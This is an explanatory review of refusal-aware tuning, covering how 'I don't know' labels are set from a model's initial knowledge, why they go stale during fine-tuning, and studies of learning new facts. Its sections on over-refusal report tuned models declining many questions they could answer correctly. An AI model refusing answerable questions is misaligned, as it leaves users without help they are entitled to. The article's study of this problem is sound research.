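# How fine-tuning changes what a language model knows, and why labels based on the initial model go out of date

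## What a model knows, and how training data is labelled from it

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. It answers many factual questions correctly using what it learned in training, but it answers many others wrongly and just as fluently. Refusal-aware tuning is a family of methods meant to reduce these wrong answers. Developers test which questions a model gets right, write "I don't know" as the desired response to the others, and train the model further on the resulting data.

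The model is tested once, before fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning then changes which questions the model can answer, but the labels are not updated, so a label that was correct at the start may be wrong by the end. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and how much harm it does.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and closed-book questions

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model produces an answer by repeating this prediction one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). A model predicts the word after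 "The capital of Mongolia is" better if its parameters somehow encode that the capital is Ulaanbaatar, so it picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the work on refusals this usually means several thousand to several tens of thousands of questions, each paired with the response the developers want, called the target or label. The initial model is the model as it stands before the fine-tuning run in question. For a question x and a target y that is N tokens long, fine-tuning lowers this quantity, the loss:

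L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to token t of the target, given the question and the target's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the target becomes more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, a training step that makes "I don't know" more probable leaves less probability for all other responses, including the correct answer. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the target suits the model.

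A closed-book question is one the model must answer without a document or a search engine. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) called this task "closed-book question answering" and argued that it shows how much knowledge a model's parameters hold. In a typical item, the question is "Where is Paris located?" and the reference answer, which the dataset supplies, is "France".

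A model knows only part of what its pre-training text contained. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models and found that closed-book accuracy rose with model size. Yet every model improved a great deal when given a passage from its own pre-training data that contained the answer. The models had therefore often failed to produce, unaided, answers that were in their training text.

For this reason researchers define knowledge by behaviour. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) ask which questions a model answers correctly instead of what it knows, partly because developers rarely disclose their pre-training data. The knowledge boundary then separates the questions a model can answer correctly under a stated test from those it cannot. Changing the prompt, marking rule or number of attempts moves the boundary.

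### Why teach a model to say "I don't know"

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains a question whose answer the model doesn't know, and the target is the correct answer, such as a person's name. Training raises the probability of that name even though nothing in the model's parameters supports it. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn a more general and undesirable behavior, which is to answer questions of this kind with a plausible name.

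Several people arrived at this conjecture. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which later tested it in a controlled experiment, cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, both from 2023, among its sources. According to The Decoder, Schulman gave a talk on truthfulness in which he described one type of hallucination (a fluent false statement) as "pattern completion behavior", where the model fails to express its own uncertainty. Goldberg, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), began by asking why reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own outputs, should work better than showing the model good answers to copy.

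If the conjecture holds, developers have a reason to keep answers the model doesn't know out of the fine-tuning data. They could delete those questions. Refusal-aware tuning instead keeps the questions and changes their target answers, so that the model is also trained to decline.

### The labelling procedure

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, set out the procedure in general form:

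1. Take a dataset of questions with reference answers, and put every question to the initial model.
2. Mark the model's answers against the reference. The share of its answers to a question that are right is the model's correctness on that question. With a single answer it can only be 0 or 1.
3. Where correctness reaches a chosen threshold, count the question as known and keep the reference answer as the target.
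4. Where correctness falls short of the threshold, count the question as unknown and write "I don't know" as the target.
5. Put both groups together and fine-tune the initial model on them.

This procedure tests the initial model to set each target as a fixed label, which is not revised during training.

The first versions date from late 2023 and differ in how they carry out the test. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked models of 3 to 13 billion parameters each question once. If the answer matched the reference, the question went into a "certain" set, otherwise into an "uncertain" one. Their main method kept the reference answer in both sets and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Only a variant in the appendix replaced the answer with an expression of ignorance, and they preferred the main method partly because replacement discards usable answers. Later researchers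 mostly replaced the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as a method with "I don't know" targets and cites its broad adoption as a reason for using it. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also treat R-Tuning as a method with such targets.

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, so the label depends less on chance. In their basic method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was correct. The training target for a known question was one of the model's own correct responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the reference answer. For an unknown question, the target was an apology and a statement that the model could not answer.

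They applied this to LLaMA2-Chat-13B with 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. Accuracy on test questions fell slightly, from 73.71% to 71.30%, and the tuned model declined to answer only 9.94% of the questions that the initial model had answered correctly.

Yang and colleagues' control run bears on the 2023 conjecture. It used the same 8,000 questions but kept the reference answers as targets for unknown questions. They estimate that the model could hardly be expected to know the answers to around a quarter of the training questions. They then tested both tuned models on 1,000 easy questions that the initial model had answered correctly. The model tuned with refusals got 95.90% right, and the model tuned with reference answers got 87.70%. Training on unfamiliar answers therefore seems to have made the model worse at questions it could already answer. This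 is one comparison on one model, and Yang and colleagues offer the explanation as an assumption.

### The assumption behind fixed labels

The procedure assumes that the model still knows the same things halfway through training as it did at the start. Zhu and colleagues point out that questions can change from unknown to known, or from known to unknown, during a run, while the training data still reflect what the initial model knew.

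Suppose the training data includes an invented question, "Who designed the town library of Aldburn?" The reference answer is Ines Calloway, a name that appeared in the pre-training text. The initial model answers "Tomas Reed", so the question is labelled "I don't know". Before reaching this question, the model trains on several thousand others, many about who designed, wrote or founded something, and gets better at retrieving such names. It would now answer "Ines Calloway", but the label is still "I don't know", so the next training step lowers the probability of a correct answer the model has only just become able to give. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict.

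Suppose instead that the initial model answers "Ines Calloway", so the label is that name. Training on the other questions disturbs the parameters that held the association, and by the middle of the run the model would answer "Tomas Reed". The label now states a fact that the model lacks, and the procedure was supposed to exclude such examples. This case looks less harmful than the first, because the label is true and may restore the association. In both cases, the fixed label has become a stale label, meaning one that no longer matches what the model knows at the current point in training.

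The 2023 papers already contained signs that fine-tuning moves the boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with ordinary fine-tuning, which used reference answers throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 41.53% to 66.53% on questions it had not seen in training from ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts. Some of that gain may reflect a change in how the model presented its answers. The marking looked for the reference answer in the first few tokens of the output, and a model fresh from pre-training may well produce other text first. This makes little difference to the labels, because a question that the initial model failed for this reason is still labelled "I don't know".

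On the same test questions, the replacement variant of R-Tuning answered 44.00% and got 87.06% of those right. It therefore answered about 38% of all the questions correctly, 28 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, but it answered only about 6% incorrectly, compared with a third for the ordinarily tuned model. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary run also trained on the reference answers to the unknown questions. But it suggests that the variant refused many questions that a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B could have answered.

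Yang and colleagues sorted every test question by the model's response before and after tuning. Their categories include wrong answers that become right and right answers that become wrong. They left the improvements to future research and treated the losses as ordinary forgetting, separate from honesty. They did not revise any labels during training to account for either change.

### Over-refusal

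Over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. Cheng, Sun and colleagues published an early measurement of it in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024). They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat for each TriviaQA question and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. They then trained the model for up to ten epochs (full passes through the data), so the same fixed label could be used ten times.

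Zhu and colleagues describe the outcome as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, with a similar fall from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. The figures are correct, but 45.05% and 28.57% measure different things. The first is the share of test questions that the initial model got right in all ten samples, and the second is the share that the tuned model got right with one response each. Averaged over the ten samples, the initial model's accuracy was at least 45.05% and probably well above it, so the loss of correct answers was probably larger than the difference between the two figures. Part of that loss was intended, because a question that the initial model got right nine times out of ten was labelled "I don't know".

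In the same results, the tuned model refused about 43% of the questions labelled as known, or 19.24% of all test questions. No choice of threshold explains these refusals.

Cheng and colleagues did not set out to measure how much of this comes from stale labels. They found that a model refuses more often as the proportion of "I don't know" labels in its training data grows, and their strict threshold produced many such labels. They also repaired much of the damage without changing the threshold. Further training with a method that rewards the model for preferring one response over another brought correct answers back up to 39.30%.

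In a side experiment, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels derived from two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, and correct answers dropped to 18.35% and 8.85%. These datasets also contained many "I don't know" labels, so the mismatch between labels and model does not explain the whole drop. Still, a model halfway through fine-tuning also differs, to a smaller degree, from the model that supplied its labels.

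An and colleagues ran the replacement form of R-Tuning on two models newer than Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, again training on TriviaQA. They scored how well each tuned model still answered the questions its initial model had got right. On TriviaQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 77.3, slightly below the 78.7 it reached when they only prompted it to abstain if uncertain. On Natural Questions, which the training did not cover, it scored 47.0 against 61.4. Qwen3-8B lost less on Natural Questions (50.3 against 55.1) and gained on both TriviaQA and a set of science exam questions. The losses may be milder partly because the training was gentler, with three epochs and a tenth of the learning rate Cheng and colleagues used.

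## How to test whether a model knows a fact

The rule for counting a question as known determines whether its label is an answer or "I don't know". Yang and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gets at least one of ten attempts right, while Cheng and colleagues require all ten. A model that is right half the time would almost certainly meet the first standard and miss the second. To show that fine-tuning made a question answerable, a researcher has to choose such a rule and allow for chance in a small number of attempts.

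### Correctness and certainty

Zhu and colleagues measure two quantities for every question. For open questions, where the model writes its own answer, they sample N = 10 answers and calculate:

correctness = (1/N) · Σ 1(âⱼ = a)

Here a is the reference answer, âⱼ is the j-th sampled answer, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If three of ten sampled answers match, the correctness is 0.3.

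Multiple-choice questions need no sampling. The model computes a probability for each option letter, and correctness is simply the probability of the right one:

correctness = p(a | q)

Certainty measures how far a model's answers agree with each other, whether or not they are right. For multiple choice it is the negative entropy of the option probabilities:

certainty = Σ p(o) · log p(o), summed over the options o

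Certainty is 0 when one option has all the probability, and −log 4, or about −1.39, when four options are equally likely. (Zhu and colleagues print the formula with an extra minus sign, which would make it plain entropy, but their text and stated range fit the version here.) If option A has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, certainty is −0.94 whichever option is right, while correctness is 0.7 if the answer is A and 0.1 if it is B.

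For open questions they use a separate small model, E, to turn each sampled answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Certainty is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

certainty = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σ cos(E(âⱼ), E(âₖ)), summed over all j ≠ k

In the example of the invented library at Aldburn, a model that answers "Tomas Reed" ten times and a model that gives ten different wrong names both have a correctness of 0. The first model has a certainty of 1. The second has a lower certainty, but how much lower is hard to predict, because two unrelated personal names may still get fairly similar vectors. A rule based only on correctness gives both models the label "I don't know".

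### The SliCK categories

Gekhman and colleagues needed a stricter test for their 2024 experiment, which depended on knowing which training questions were new to the model. They called their method SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pre-trained. Such a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they used a few-shot prompt, placing four solved questions of the same kind before each test question.

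They prepared ten of these prompts for each type of question, with different solved examples in each. For every prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That makes 10 × (1 + 16) = 170 answers per question, which they sorted into four categories:

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example question and reference answer |
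|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | never right | never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

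PaLM 2-S answered the Toledo District question with "Belmopan" for some prompts and "Punta Gorda" for others. For the Scott McGrew question, the model's greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", while "journalist" appeared only among its sampled answers.

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from simple facts in the Wikidata database. Gekhman and colleagues report that 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown, but their detailed counts for the training questions give 24%, 25%, 17% and 34%.

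Sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million model calls, which the paper gives as the main reason for studying only one model. The resulting Unknown category was fairly reliable, since PaLM 2-S got no more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning on other questions. With fewer than ten prompts, more answerable questions were labelled Unknown. The paper also tested a method that needs less computation, which asks the model whether the reference answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True". When the cut-off was set so that a similar share of questions counted as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of them correctly than it did with the original sorting method.

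### How the boundary depends on the test

Suppose a model has a fixed chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. The table gives the calculated probability that the question is labelled unknown under each of four rules.

| True chance of a right answer | Never right in 170 tries | Never right in 10 | Right in fewer than 5 of 10 | Not right in all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
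| 5% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 3% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% |

A question that a model answers correctly 30% of the time counts as known under the SliCK rule, but usually as unknown under a rule that requires half of the answers to be right. For PaLM 2-S, 36% of EntityQuestions is unknown if that means "never right in 170 tries", and at least 53% is unknown if it means "right less than half the time". The increase comes from the WeaklyKnown questions, which the model never gets right with greedy decoding. If a model produced the same string in more than half of its samples, greedy decoding would produce it too, because each token would have to be the most probable one at its step. The sampled answers to WeaklyKnown questions are therefore almost always right less than half the time. Adding the MaybeKnown questions that the model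 usually gets wrong would raise the unknown share further.

The difference between the two sets matters for stale labels. The first consists mostly of facts that the model can hardly produce. The second also includes many facts that the model produces occasionally, and a modest amount of training could make it produce them often enough to count as known.

The boundary between known and unknown facts also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is. Lower temperatures favour the answers that are already most probable. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.3, one wrong answer 0.6 and another 0.1. At temperature 1, which Zhu and colleagues used, an average of 30% of sampled answers are correct. At 0.5, the setting in SliCK, each probability is in effect squared and rescaled, and the share drops to about 20%. With greedy decoding, which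 always picks the most probable token, it is 0%. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models to abstain, therefore describes the boundary as an estimate that depends on the model's current state, the number of samples and the decoding settings, rather than as proof that a fact is missing from the parameters.

### Sampling error

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate, meaning the share of answers it would get right over an unlimited number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k right answers in N attempts is:

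P(k) = [N! / (k!(N−k)!)] · pᵏ · (1−p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

With N = 10 and p = 0.3, the model has about a 15% chance of giving five or more right answers and passing a threshold of 0.5 by luck.

A run with no right answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that sometimes answers correctly can still fail N times in a row. The chance of that is (1−p)ᴺ, where p is the true rate of right answers. Huang and colleagues calculate how high that rate could still be after N failures. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is 31.2% for 8 samples, 17.1% for 16, 8.9% for 32 and 4.6% for 64. By the same formula, the limit is 26% after ten failures and 1.7% after 170. The 1.7% limit is a little too low for SliCK, because its 170 answers come from only ten prompts and an eleventh might work better.

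The problem gets worse when researchers compare two tests. Suppose someone samples ten answers from a model, does nothing to it, and samples ten more. The second score is as likely to be higher as lower, so the chance that it is higher is half the chance that the two scores differ:

| True rate | Chance of equal scores | Chance that the second score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 27% |
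| 0.01 | 83% | 9% |

So a report that 40% of questions "improved" after fine-tuning could describe a model that hadn't changed at all.

Selecting questions by their first score adds a bias in one direction. If 1,000 questions all have a true rate of 0.3 and we label them with a threshold of 0.5, about 850 get the label "I don't know". When we test the same model again, about 47% of those 850 score higher than before, because questions that scored low by chance the first time were more likely to get that label. About 128 of the 850 reach 0.5 and appear to have become answerable, while about 128 of the 150 questions labelled as known drop below 0.5 and appear forgotten.

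The total number of known questions hardly changes in this example because the errors in the two directions cancel out. A small number of samples per question can therefore give an accurate overall share even when some individual labels are wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took eight responses per question from 13 models. By resampling their data, they found that eight responses give the overall share of questions passing a threshold to within about half a percentage point. They also warn that a single response can misclassify an individual fact.

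To show that fine-tuning changed what a model knows, researchers therefore need to retest the initial model as a control. The cleanest version uses three sets of answers, two from the initial model and a third from the tuned model. Researchers use the first set only to label the questions. Comparing the second set with the third removes the selection bias, because neither was used to choose the questions. Comparing the first with the second shows how many questions change status by chance alone. The number of samples, the prompts, the temperature and the marking must be the same for all three sets.

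Multiple-choice correctness is a probability that the model computes directly, so luck in sampling can't explain a rise in it. Zhu and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They report that, after a short trial fine-tuning, correctness rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. But that figure includes any increase, however small, and a model's probabilities may also shift when the options appear in a different order. Retesting the initial model with the options reordered would be a useful control, because it would show how large a change can occur without fine-tuning. In their own multiple-choice tests, Calderon and colleagues guarded against order effects by shuffling the options so that the right answer appeared equally often in each position.

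### Prompt wording, answer matching and lucky guesses

Repeating a test with the same prompts and marking reveals only sampling error. If a prompt's wording keeps the model from giving an answer it knows, or the marking rejects a correct answer, the same mistake appears in both tests.

The evidence on wording is mixed. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of solved examples in the prompt affected PaLM 2-S's answers, even though all the examples had the same form as the test question. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of each question, one close to the source text and one more natural. In 104 statistical tests across 13 models, they found no significant difference in success rates after correcting for the number of tests. These results are compatible because the success rate over a whole set of questions can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and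 others from wrong to right. Calderon and colleagues also mostly tested models that had already learned to follow instructions, which may be less sensitive to wording. Several prompts still seem safer than one for labelling single questions.

The direction of a question has a clearer effect. A model that can say where the band Oasis played its first show may fail when asked which band played its first show at that club. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it could reproduce in their original context. Without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9% of them in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. The same fact can therefore count as known on a multiple-choice test and unknown on an open-ended one.

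The simplest way to mark a model's answer is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its wording is the same as the reference answer's. This almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers that are worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that exact match had rejected and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference.

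In *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), exact match found only 19 to 40% of all correct answers, depending on the type of question, whereas a second language model acting as judge found nearly all of them. This is consistent with the earlier result because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 in the *Inside-Out* data, so most rejected answers were wrong even though exact match rejected most of the right ones. The paper also seems to count each distinct wording once, however often the model produced it, so exact match probably misses a smaller share of correct answers in ordinary samples.

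Part of a gain after fine-tuning may come only from a change in how the model presents its answers, as with Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA-13B. Few-shot prompts reduce this risk because they show the initial model the expected format too. A judge that accepts paraphrases also helps. Calderon and colleagues marked their answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had GPT-5 re-mark 4,160 of them, and the two models agreed on 98.2%.

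Even with a good judge, the tester has to decide how to score answers that are neither right nor wrong. Calderon and colleagues leave out refusals and partly correct answers, and divide the number of right answers by the number of right and wrong ones. In their example, eight responses contain three right answers, one wrong answer, two partly correct ones and two that can't be graded, so the score is 0.75. Dividing by all eight would give 0.375 and put the question below a 0.5 threshold instead of above it. The excluded responses made up less than 5% of their data, but a chat model that already declines some questions could produce many more.

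Lucky guesses have the opposite effect and cause too many questions to be counted as known. A guess is more likely to succeed when there are few possible answers and some are common. Suppose a model knows nothing about a musician but names the right genre 2% of the time. Over 170 attempts, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once, so SliCK would almost certainly count the question as known. Taking more samples therefore reduces false "unknown" labels but increases false "known" ones.

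Using SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues classed only 3% of the "What type of music does [someone] play?" questions as HighlyKnown, but 45% as MaybeKnown and 25% as WeaklyKnown. This may be partly because a musician can fit several genres while the dataset lists one. Guessing common genres would also produce this pattern. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues avoided such questions and used four types that are hard to guess and have one clear answer: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author.

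### Knowledge that sampling does not reach

A model can fail every attempt at a question and still hold some information about the answer. *Inside-Out* was an attempt to measure how often this happens in three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. These are close in size to the models in most work on refusal-aware tuning. For each of about 1,700 questions, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. They then defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

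K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The value of K depends on how the answers are scored. The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked. They can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the text) and predicts whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score does, the model has what is called hidden knowledge.

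One question put to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Of the six candidate answers, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's own probabilities put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Asking the model to judge each answer put five in the right order, and using the probe put all eight in the right order.

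Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On about one in six of those questions (9% of the total), the probe still ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate. The 9% fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

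Some of this could come from the form of the answers. The right answers in the probe's training data all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe may have learned to prefer neat, dataset-style names, and the reference answers that the researchers added by hand have the same style. It is also unclear how much of the hidden knowledge fine-tuning could bring out. When the researchers used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

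Calderon and colleagues tested much larger and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without access to their internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to the fact, often around a hundred words. They counted a fact as encoded if the model then supplied the missing name or date in more than half of its gradable responses, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model had the same success rate on each of four questions asked without that text, two in each direction.

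| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning first | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

The gap between the first two columns is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counts as "encoded" after one success in context but doesn't count as "known" if the model fails even one of four questions. In most models, the most common failure was on reverse questions alone, so the gap would be smaller in a dataset that asks only in the original direction. Still, the two small Gemma models, which are the closest in size to those used in refusal-aware tuning, could answer questions about well under half of the facts they had encoded. A test that relies on direct questions would label many of the remaining facts "I don't know",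 the same label it would give to facts the model had never stored.

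## What happens when the missing answers are in the training data

Refusal-aware tuning removes the correct answer from every question the initial model gets wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves those answers in, so the model trains on facts it couldn't produce before. Researchers have used this simpler case to measure how quickly a model learns unknown facts and how many known facts it loses in the process. Either change can make a label based on the initial model out of date.

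### Slow learning in PaLM 2-S

In their 2024 experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers. The share of Unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. These were questions the initial model had answered incorrectly in all 170 SliCK attempts. Every set had the same mix of 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, spouses and capitals. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model couldn't learn their answers from the training data.

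Each run updated all of the model's parameters and lasted 50 epochs. The researchers compared the model when its accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, with the model at epoch 50, by which time it answered every training question correctly.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. At its best epoch it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, whatever the mix. It learned the rest later, and its test accuracy fell as it did so. With equal numbers of Known and Unknown examples, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best epoch and 38.8% at epoch 50. With only Unknown examples, it went from 37.5% to 25.8%. ("Learned" here means that the model gave the right answer to the training question as worded, which is less than being able to use the fact elsewhere.)

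The losses were on questions the initial model could already answer. After training on Unknown examples alone, PaLM 2-S got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions right at the best epoch, but only 55.8% at epoch 50. After 50 epochs of training on HighlyKnown examples instead, it still got 98.4% of those test questions right.

### The linear model and the question of cause

Gekhman and colleagues then summarised all their runs with one equation:

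accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (K / N) + β₂ · (U / N)

Here N is the size of the training set, K is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the number of Unknown examples it has learned so far. They recorded these numbers after every epoch of every run and looked for the coefficients that fitted best:

| Test questions | β₀ | β₁ (Known) | β₂ (Unknown) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
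| Same 12 kinds of fact as in training | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| Seven other kinds of fact | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in test accuracy that the equation accounts for. Since β₁ and β₂ are about the same size, learning one Unknown example roughly cancels the benefit of learning one Known example. The main test had 10,481 questions, so a β₂ of −8.3 means about one fewer correct test answer for every seven Unknown examples learned. The second row shows that learning where unfamiliar places are located also lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions, such as who founded a company.

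The equation alone doesn't show that learning Unknown examples causes the damage. The model learns more Unknown examples as the number of epochs rises, so anything else that builds up over a long run would also contribute to the −8.3. Successive epochs of one run also resemble each other, which makes the fit look more reliable than it would with the same number of separate runs.

The experiment's design provides better evidence, because the researchers chose the share of Unknown examples themselves. When they removed those examples, the model lost little accuracy between its best epoch and epoch 50, so long training alone is not enough to cause the damage. It's still unclear why the Unknown examples cause it. Once a model answers a training question correctly, the loss on that question is small and further training on it barely changes the parameters. An Unknown example keeps causing larger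 changes until the model has learned it. The damage could come from the total amount of change to the parameters rather than from the new facts themselves.

The straight line is also only approximate. For the half-and-half set at epoch 50, the equation gives 36.4%, but the measured accuracy was 38.8%. For the set with only Unknown examples, it gives 28.6%, and the measured accuracy was 25.8%. So accuracy seems to fall faster as Known examples become scarce.

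A wrong answer after training could mean the model has lost the fact, or that it still holds the fact but no longer produces it. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucinations and leave the distinction to later research. The distinction matters for labels because a model that still holds the fact could start producing it again later in the same run.

### A replication with a cleaner control

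Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the main result on three other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026). Gekhman worked on both papers, so the replication isn't fully independent.

Each model was trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested on held-out HighlyKnown questions to see what it would lose. In the first one to two epochs, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. The fall levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of the new facts. In a control run on the HighlyKnown questions alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

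They also repeated the run while letting only some of the parameters change. A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. Every run in this table except the control used the same 16,000 questions:

| What changed during training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
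|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Input half of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Output half of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, known facts only (control) | none in training | 95.8% |

The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. Training on unfamiliar answers did little harm as long as the model didn't learn them. The total amount of change in the model could still be the cause, since a model with most of its parameters frozen also changes less.

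The two larger models lost somewhat less. Their held-out accuracy ended at 85 to 86%, compared with 95 to 97% in the control runs.

Accuracy fell more on questions the models knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell from about 64% to 43% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from about 63% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from about 68% to 49% for Qwen2.5-7B. These questions are the most likely to be near a labelling threshold, so a modest drop in accuracy is enough to change their labels.

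Qwen2.5-1.5B initially scored around 15 to 17% on WeaklyKnown questions. It stayed near 14% when trained on the full mixture, but dropped to 4 or 5% when trained on HighlyKnown questions alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising on easy facts may make a model worse at retrieving obscure ones. If that's right, a training set with no new facts can still move some questions from known to unknown.

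### Keeping the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues propose two remedies. If developers don't want the model to learn the new facts, they can freeze most of it and train only the attention layers. That worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B, as the table shows, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it's enough in general. For the 7 to 8 billion parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block doesn't prevent the losses, and that developers have to train only one of the block's weight matrices.

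If the new facts are wanted, they recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, save a frozen copy as a "teacher", and then continue training on the full data with a different loss:

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. With λ = 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts and still answered 90.8% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limit changes to the parameters instead of the outputs reached only 80 to 83% on the held-out questions. This is some evidence that the total amount of change to the parameters isn't what causes the drop in accuracy.

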